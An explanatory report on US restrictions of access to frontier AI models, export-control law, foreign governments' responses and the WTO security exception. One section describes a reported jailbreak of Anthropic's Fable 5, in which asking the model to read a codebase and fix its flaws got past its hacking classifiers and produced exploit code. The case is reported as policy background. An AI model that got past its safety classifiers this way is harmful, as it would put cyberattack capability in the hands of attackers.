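# How countries respond when access to frontier AI models is restricted: retaliation, substitution and fragmentation

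## How access to a frontier model can be restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies make these models, most of them in the United States and China, and customers elsewhere use them from abroad. An access restriction is a government or company rule that stops some people or organisations from using a model because of their country, nationality or ownership. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from two of the newest models of the American AI company Anthropic for almost three weeks, and China has since drafted export limits on its own large models. Countries that lose access can respond in several ways, and their responses affect trade, the AI market and governments' willingness to cooperate on AI safety.

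### Ways of using a model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes them in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) as parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. Anyone with this file, the accompanying code and enough computing power can run the model, but people without the file have to go through someone who has it.

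Most users are in the second position. They type into an app or a website, and the model runs on the provider's computers. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these APIs are built into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, so a company can depend on a model that its staff never open directly. Large cloud companies also host other developers' models and sell access to them. A cloud company may keep a copy of the weights in a data centre in the customer's country, but the customer does not hold that copy.

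Hosted models run on machines that someone else controls, and the provider can end access very quickly by refusing requests. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers on the same day that it announced the June 2026 directive.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once a user in another country has the weights, the developer can no longer cut off access. A government can order the developer to take down the download page or to keep its next model closed, but existing copies keep working, and their holders can make more. This gives other countries some security, but the largest models need many expensive chips to run, and having last year's weights does not entitle a country to this year's.

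### Who restricts, and by what test

Companies routinely restrict access, mostly through their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. A company can change its list at any time. When a government imposes the restriction, the company risks penalties if it keeps serving the customer, and other governments can complain to the government responsible. The two kinds of restriction can look the same to the customer, because the company closes the account either way.

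Restrictions also differ in the criterion they use. The simplest is the location of the user or shipment. Providers can roughly determine a user's location from an internet address, but users can evade this check by routing their traffic through another country. A restriction based on nationality applies wherever the person is, so one on French citizens would cover a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Lyon. Providers generally do not know their users' citizenship, which makes it hard to apply such a restriction to only some of their customers.

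An ownership test restricts access according to who owns the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic barred firms more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, wherever those firms operate. Governments also use ownership tests, often combined with restrictions based on location. The November 2026 US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting.

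### How US export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the authority to impose these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations.

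An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies them to nearly everything located in the United States and nearly everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover some foreign products that contain controlled US components or were made with US technology. They exclude published information and software, so an American company can post an open-weight model for anyone in the world to download without applying for a license.

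Whether an exporter needs a licence for a covered item depends on the item's classification, the destination, the customer and the intended use. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled item a code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that the regulations cover but the list does not mention are labelled EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence. Where the rules require a licence, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, such as a presumption of approval for some countries and of denial for others. Licence exceptions let exporters skip the application if they meet set conditions.

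Under US rules, exports include physical shipments, files sent abroad, and releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the last of these a deemed export. The regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so letting an Indian engineer on a work visa study controlled designs in California counts as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

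American export rules also apply outside the United States. A German firm that sends an American item on to Brazil is re-exporting it and may need a licence from Washington. If the firm shows controlled American technology to an employee from a third country, that counts as a "deemed re-export". Foreign software that contains controlled American software is generally exempt if the American share is no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if the product is going to one of a few embargoed countries. Anyone who complies with American law must still comply with other countries' export laws, which becomes important when two governments restrict each other.

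All of this is public and slow, but BIS also has a quicker tool, the "is informed" letter. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), BIS can notify one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The item need not be on the control list, and the public learns of the requirement only if someone publishes the letter. Congress may not learn of it either. Agencies must submit general rules to Congress before the rules take effect, but GAO notes that the statute exempts rules addressed to a single identified entity, which seems to cover these letters. The June 2026 directive was an "is informed" letter.

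Whether hosted access to a model is an export remains unsettled. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also held that a foreigner's remote use of software on an American server was not an export, so long as that person could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrows this position for large amounts of computing power but does not abandon it.

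On that reasoning, a chatbot's user receives nothing controlled, because the user sees only answers and never the weights, architecture or source code. The best counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. If enough replies add up to a copy of the model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can also, with effort, work back from object code (the form of a program that a computer executes) to the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export.

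The analogy works well for foreigners inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For them, the better argument is that the model itself never leaves the country. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing a controlled item. That theory would cover particular answers about, say, a weapon component, but not obviously a whole model that mostly answers other questions.

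### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

Weights are an easier case, since transferring the file is enough to transfer the model. BIS tried once to put them on the control list. On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091. In the rule's opening text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that the most capable models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

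The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Open-weight models were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published open-weight model on common benchmarks. Each better open-weight release could therefore have exempted more closed models. In effect, BIS was controlling only the closed models that were ahead of open ones, and the control would have narrowed as that lead shrank.

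The licensing terms in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, combine the tests of location, ownership and nationality. Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 favoured places, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could use a licence exception. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial. India, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list, so an Indian company's London subsidiary would have faced the same presumption as its parent. But a company from a favoured place could store weights in most other countries if the data centre met security guidelines. The rule also exempted deemed exports to the permanent regular employees of favoured companies, which implies that BIS thought a foreign employee's access to weights could be a deemed export.

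The control also applied to weights that a foreign developer produced in its own country, if the developer had trained the model on advanced chips subject to American rules. It did not stop anyone from querying a model, so a customer in Delhi could have kept using an American model through an API.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had not specifically addressed the status of the controls on model weights. A year later GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The BIS regulations still contained a paragraph on model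 weights in August 2026. The government therefore had an unenforced control on weights on its books when it acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it used a letter instead.

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that dealt with remote computing (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Closed weights of American origin are still subject to the regulations in general, so BIS can presumably impose a licence requirement on them by letter. But foreign governments can no longer consult a published entry to learn in advance which models are restricted and for whom.

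### Trade rules and the responses open to an excluded country

The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) give governments common rules for disputes over trade measures. The WTO has more than 160 members, including the United States and China. Many of the rules concern tariffs, the taxes that a government charges on imported goods. Each member has promised not to raise its tariffs above certain ceilings. Members have also promised to treat their trading partners equally, which is called most-favoured-nation treatment. If a member gives an advantage to one country's goods, it must give the same advantage to like goods from every other member. These duties bind governments, so a company that chooses on its own to refuse foreign customers does not break them.

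The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services, and the services agreement is looser. A member must generally treat foreign service suppliers alike, but it has to open its market to them and treat them as well as its own firms only in the sectors it has chosen to list. Chips are goods, while access to a hosted model looks much more like a service. That access does not pass through customs, so a government that wants to retaliate with tariffs will usually have to target something else. Both agreements contain a security exception (Article XXI in the goods agreement) that lets a state break the rules to protect its essential security interests.

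A country that has lost access to a frontier model, or fears losing it, has five main responses. It can complain at the WTO or through diplomatic channels. It can close its market to the restricting country's products through tariffs, special taxes or bans. If it controls something the other country's industry needs, such as a mineral or a chipmaking machine, it can withhold it with its own export controls. It can replace the foreign model with one built or controlled domestically. And it can pass laws that require companies to store or process data inside the country.

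## The June 2026 cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments outside the United States first had to choose among these responses in June 2026, when the US government issued an order against two Anthropic models. According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking). Anyone who got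 past the classifiers could in principle use Mythos 5's abilities.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model. The requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person in the country, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the letter. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost access to the company's newest models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

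Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all users, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow finding.

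Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither is an obvious basis for excluding Canadians and Japanese. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds, regardless of purpose, "without precedent". The Harvard Law Review essay pointed out that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

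Commerce also had to treat answering a prompt as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice on remote access. Mayer Brown further pointed to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access. It argued that legislators would have little reason to propose this if BIS already had the authority, although Congress sometimes writes into law powers that an agency already claims.

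### Why the government acted

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found one for Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as diversion, meaning that military intelligence services in China, Russia or another country of concern might use the models.

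Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had brushed off warnings about it. One of them called this "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a "last resort after begging them for hours", a remark that also appears in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

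Some of the distrust predated the jailbreak. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that the company had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

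Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic considered this a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, rather than a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of them. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

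Over the next two weeks Anthropic went through Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anyone can obtain Kimi K2.7 freely, so on this evidence the bypass would have given a Chinese or Russian intelligence service nothing it did not already have.

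Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow technical question, since it named the models it tested and described what they did. Lutnick had given the company no such detail, and on 18 June two members of Congress from each party were still asking Commerce for its technical evaluations (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). But Anthropic's tests covered a single bypass, so they can't show how Fable would hold up against the next one, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. In the House of Lords, a member claimed that the UK's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both models (Hansard, *Artificial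 Intelligence*, 2026).

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that, when members asked whether BIS had done this work itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve such a letter. But Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The accounts are compatible if officials thought that even very strong safeguards left too much risk, but Kessler did not say this.

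An official told Axios on the first night that the model also had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This reason doesn't depend on how good Fable's safeguards were, and it should trouble allies more than the other reasons, because they had systems to harden too.

Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation for an earlier dispute. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness. The cybersecurity researcher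 Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, arguing that it had advertised its product as dangerous and had little reason to complain when a government believed it. A White House official told Axios that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily from the start, and on 15 June senior researchers went to the Commerce Department. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, that a model's answers are informational material of the kind American sanctions law exempts.

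Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a power company in Canada could not. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for everyone. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

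Four days later, in a letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, he withdrew the remaining licence requirements for both models, including those for deemed exports (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). This was eighteen days after the order, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also stops more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

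Neither side has said which of these things led the government to lift the restrictions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that day that the reason was unclear. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak had exposed nothing unusual, so closing it can't have removed much risk. The promises look like the larger concession. In its 30 June statement, Anthropic also said that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners, so officials kept some say over foreign access even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

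### What other governments did

The European Commission was the first to respond, on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures taken in response "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). His reported statement did not refer to the WTO, although non-discrimination is also the central idea of most-favoured-nation treatment. Regnier said that the Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users. He also presented the episode as another argument for European technological sovereignty, for which the Commission had published a plan on 3 June (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

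Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, was friendlier the next day. She wrote on social media that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Ralf Wintergerst, the president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, was blunter. He complained in APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) that Germany and Europe depended on the goodwill of the US government for the strongest models. In the week of 22 June, a senior EU policymaker discussed the ban on a trip to Washington. Virkkunen said she had also raised it with the Trump administration and that the EU had been speaking with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

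The G7 leaders happened to be meeting at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne that several delegates had discussed a way around the order with Lutnick on the fringes of the opening dinner, under which the United States would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies. At the leaders' lunch with AI executives on 17 June, hardly anyone confronted Trump. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told Politico that the group had not addressed the suspension "head-on". Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU avoided a fuss and pressed for closer collaboration. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful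 models responsibly.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, also worried that the United States could cut off his country at any time (PoweredByAI, *World leaders want American AI*, 2026).

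Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order privately asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for the UK alone. In public the government said little against the order. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and would not discuss American export decisions, and pointed to £1.6 billion of spending on British AI companies and hardware. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" where critical infrastructure relies on a single provider, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

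Japan's response is less clear. Its government and some of its financial institutions had gained access to Mythos only days before the order, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). But that was the version Anthropic had introduced in April. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Japan may have lost less than the headlines suggested. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the Japanese finance ministry had formally asked Washington for an explanation, though the site is weak evidence for this. It also reported that a draft national AI plan of 19 June named Mythos as a cybersecurity concern. South Korea also attended the summit as a guest, but Newsday's account gives no reaction from Seoul.

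China had the least to lose directly, because Anthropic already refused to serve it. Politico and Reuters, in their accounts of the summit, described China as the rival that Western leaders wanted to keep away from frontier models, and neither reported a response from Beijing. China has since drafted limits on exports of its own models, but nothing links them directly to the June order.

As far as public reporting shows, none of these governments imposed a tariff, filed a formal trade complaint or banned an American product over the order. They complained, asked for exemptions and talked about building their own models. The order lasted only 18 days, much less than a trade case or new tariff normally takes to prepare. Allied governments also wanted the models back, and their best chance was an American concession that a public dispute might have delayed. Politicians outside government had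 less reason to be careful, but they did not ask for retaliation either. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected reactions from France, Finland, Germany and Britain, and the speakers mostly wanted to develop domestic AI or pool computing power with other middle-sized countries.

Foreign governments could wait because the shutdown also hit companies in the United States and seemed likely to be temporary. The Next Web reported that insiders expected Trump to lift the order for everyone instead of granting national exemptions. The governments' restraint therefore does not prove that access restrictions have no diplomatic consequences. A permanent ban, or one that spared American customers, might have drawn a different response.

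### Who gets new models first

Before June, Anthropic itself largely chose the early users of Mythos, including foreign institutions. The EU's cybersecurity agency received access at the start of June. Since July, the US government has played a larger part in choosing early users, though mostly by agreement with the developers and without a published rule.

The agreement rests on an executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. Axios reported that Sacks had made sure the order avoided a licensing regime. The government nevertheless got involved in releases before the framework was ready. Mayer Brown noted that on 26 June another developer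 announced it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told officials who the partners were. The developer called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. One of OpenAI's models also went through government reviews, which OpenAI said were not sustainable.

When Kessler testified in July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary path in the executive order. He expected more rules on model releases but doubted that more regulation meant more national security. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

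Foreign customers have reason to share the objection, because a private letter gives them no warning. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could work out technical thresholds and then publish them through a temporary category on its control list. Instead, BIS removed the list's only entry for model weights in the November rule. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the withdrawal of the June order as the latest in a series of reversals. Foreign companies deciding whether to build on an American model have little other evidence to guide them.

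As of December 2026, the June licence requirement is no longer in force, and foreign customers can use Fable as Americans do. Access to Mythos is more limited and reached Europe in September. Foreign customers have no assurance that this access will last. BIS can still issue the kind of letter it used in June, and that order ended before the lawsuit could stop it. Commerce can also argue that a company that has promised early access, as Anthropic has, knows what officials expect of it. When MEPs later questioned Anthropic, the Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said the episode showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had assumed (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

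A second order might also be easier to keep in place. Anthropic cut off its American customers in June because it could not tell them apart from foreigners, and those customers had good reason to press for a reversal. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to identify users who are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If AI providers build reliable nationality checks, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access, and foreign governments would have fewer allies inside the United States.

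## What trade law allows: Article XXI and the security exception

No government took the June 2026 directive to the WTO, so nobody knows for certain how WTO rules apply to a model cut-off. Older disputes over transit routes, pirated sports broadcasts and steel give a fair idea. If Washington again ordered an American company to refuse all foreign nationals, this time for years, and Canada complained, Canada would first have to show that the order breaks a WTO rule. The United States would then argue that the security exception excuses it.

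### Which rule a cut-off might break

Canada would prefer to argue under the goods agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers exports as well as imports. Under its equal-treatment rule, Article I, Washington could not exempt Britain from a licence requirement while applying it to Canada. Article XI lets members tax exports but not prohibit or restrict them, and a licence requirement that officials use to refuse shipments counts as a restriction even if it applies equally to every country. These rules plainly apply to advanced chips and would probably apply to a disk containing model weights.

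Most foreign customers use hosted models and never receive a disk. WTO members have argued since the 1990s over whether even a downloaded program, which the buyer keeps, is a good or a service, partly because some want to charge customs duties on digital transmissions. In 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, applied the services rules to music sold over the internet in China. A panel, the three people who first hear a case, would most likely do the same with a subscription to a hosted model. Canada could point out that the US Commerce Department treated access as an export when it demanded a licence, but how a country's own law classifies something does not settle the question at the WTO.

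Canada has a much weaker case under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The agreement's equal-treatment rule protects only foreign services and their suppliers, and the extra duties in sectors that a member has listed also protect only foreign suppliers. The order cuts off a Canadian hospital as a customer but does nothing to any Canadian supplier of models. GATS also has no counterpart to GATT's Article XI. The negotiators were evidently worried about governments that keep out foreign banks and telephone companies, and they wrote hardly anything about governments that restrict exports of their own services.

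Canada might still have a narrower claim, because GATS also covers measures that affect how foreign firms supply their services, including what those firms may buy and use. If a Toronto consultancy with clients in Chicago loses access to the model while its American competitors keep it, Canada can argue that the United States treats foreign suppliers worse than its own in a sector it promised to open. If Washington exempts British consultancies but not Canadian ones, Canada can claim equal treatment even without such a promise. No panel has considered an argument like this, and it would help only Canadian firms that compete in the American market, so the hospital would still have no claim.

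The nationality test causes Canada another difficulty. The GATT rules depend on where a product goes, not on who buys it. If a Canadian engineer in Boston loses access, Canada has no claim under the GATT, because nothing leaves the United States.

### The words of the exception

If Canada did establish a breach, the United States would turn to GATT Article XXI or its services twin, Article XIV bis. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint both. Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action fits one of three circumstances. It must be an action

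- "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived";
- relating to "the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment; or
- "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The services version of the exception keeps the emergency clause word for word and adds fusionable materials to fissionable ones. Because arms are goods, it replaces the arms clause with one on services supplied directly or indirectly "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". It also requires members to inform the Council for Trade in Services, as fully as possible, when they take or end such a measure. A confidential letter from BIS to one company is hard to reconcile with that duty.

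Both articles also let a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. In a dispute over a model, the United States could therefore withhold the most important evidence, such as the details of a jailbreak or an intelligence report on who was using the model.

### The first ruling: Russia, 2019

The first panel report to interpret Article XXI was the WTO's *Russia* (2019), on Ukraine's challenge to Russian limits on Ukrainian trade with Central Asia. Russia had made Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and had banned the transit of some goods. Ukraine asked for talks in September 2016, and the panel published its report more than two and a half years later.

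Russia did not try to show that the restrictions complied with the GATT. It argued that each member decides for itself when Article XXI applies, so the panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States, which took part as a third party, also considered the issue one that a panel could not review.

The panel accepted that "which it considers" could grammatically govern the whole of Article XXI(b), including the three listed circumstances. It rejected that reading because the list limits a government's discretion, and the limit would be useless if that government could decide for itself whether it had kept within it. Outsiders can also establish whether a war is going on.

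The panel found support in the negotiating record, which Weiler and colleagues excerpt. In 1947 the American delegate said the exception must not be so wide that countries could protect their industries "under the guise of security". His example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it tightly controlled its own exports. So the American drafters expected the clause to cover export controls, but they had in mind controls adopted during a world war.

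The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise defence, military or public-order concerns. The government must have acted during the emergency. It must also name the security interests at stake, and describe them more specifically the further the emergency is from armed conflict. The measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests, but the government alone judges whether it is necessary.

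The panel ruled in Russia's favour. The United Nations General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between the two countries, and Russia had imposed the restrictions during that conflict. Russia had barely explained which interests it was protecting, but the panel found the explanation "minimally satisfactory" given the war on its border. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

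### The rulings of 2020 and 2022

Qatar's case against Saudi Arabia showed that a government can prove an emergency and still lose. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Qatar complained that Saudi authorities were letting a pirate service, beoutQ, rebroadcast the Qatari broadcaster beIN's matches and were making it nearly impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers. Saudi Arabia relied on Article 73 of the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which follows the wording of Article XXI.

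In June 2020 the panel applied the tests from the Russian case. It accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping Saudi lawyers away from Qatari clients was a plausible part of ending all contact. But it found no connection between Saudi security and the refusal to prosecute pirates, a refusal that also hurt rights holders from countries outside the quarrel. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries ended the case after they had reconciled.

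The United States then lost five cases in December 2022. Four concerned the tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium that it had imposed in 2018, arguing that imports were weakening industries its defence relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each complained. Third World Network, a non-profit organisation that follows trade talks, reports that the panels found Washington had not acted in time of war or other emergency, and recommended that it bring the tariffs into line with its obligations. Because of that finding, the panels did not need to decide whether the tariffs were a plausible way to protect national defence.

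In the fifth case, the United States had required goods made in Hong Kong to be labelled as coming from China, after Beijing tightened its control over the territory in 2020. The panel said that an emergency must be of the utmost gravity, in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. It accepted that the United States and other governments were seriously concerned about Hong Kong, but found no such emergency because trade and cooperation had largely continued. This test is stricter than the "heightened tension or crisis" of the Russian case, and it comes from a dispute about American relations with China.

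### The American view

The United States considers all five rulings wrong. It holds that the exception is self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it decides both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the three circumstances exists. Its paper *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), released just before a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon (Office of the US Trade Representative [USTR], 2026), proposes writing this view into the rules. Members would adopt a binding interpretation of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property, and a panel faced with a security claim would only record that a member had made it.

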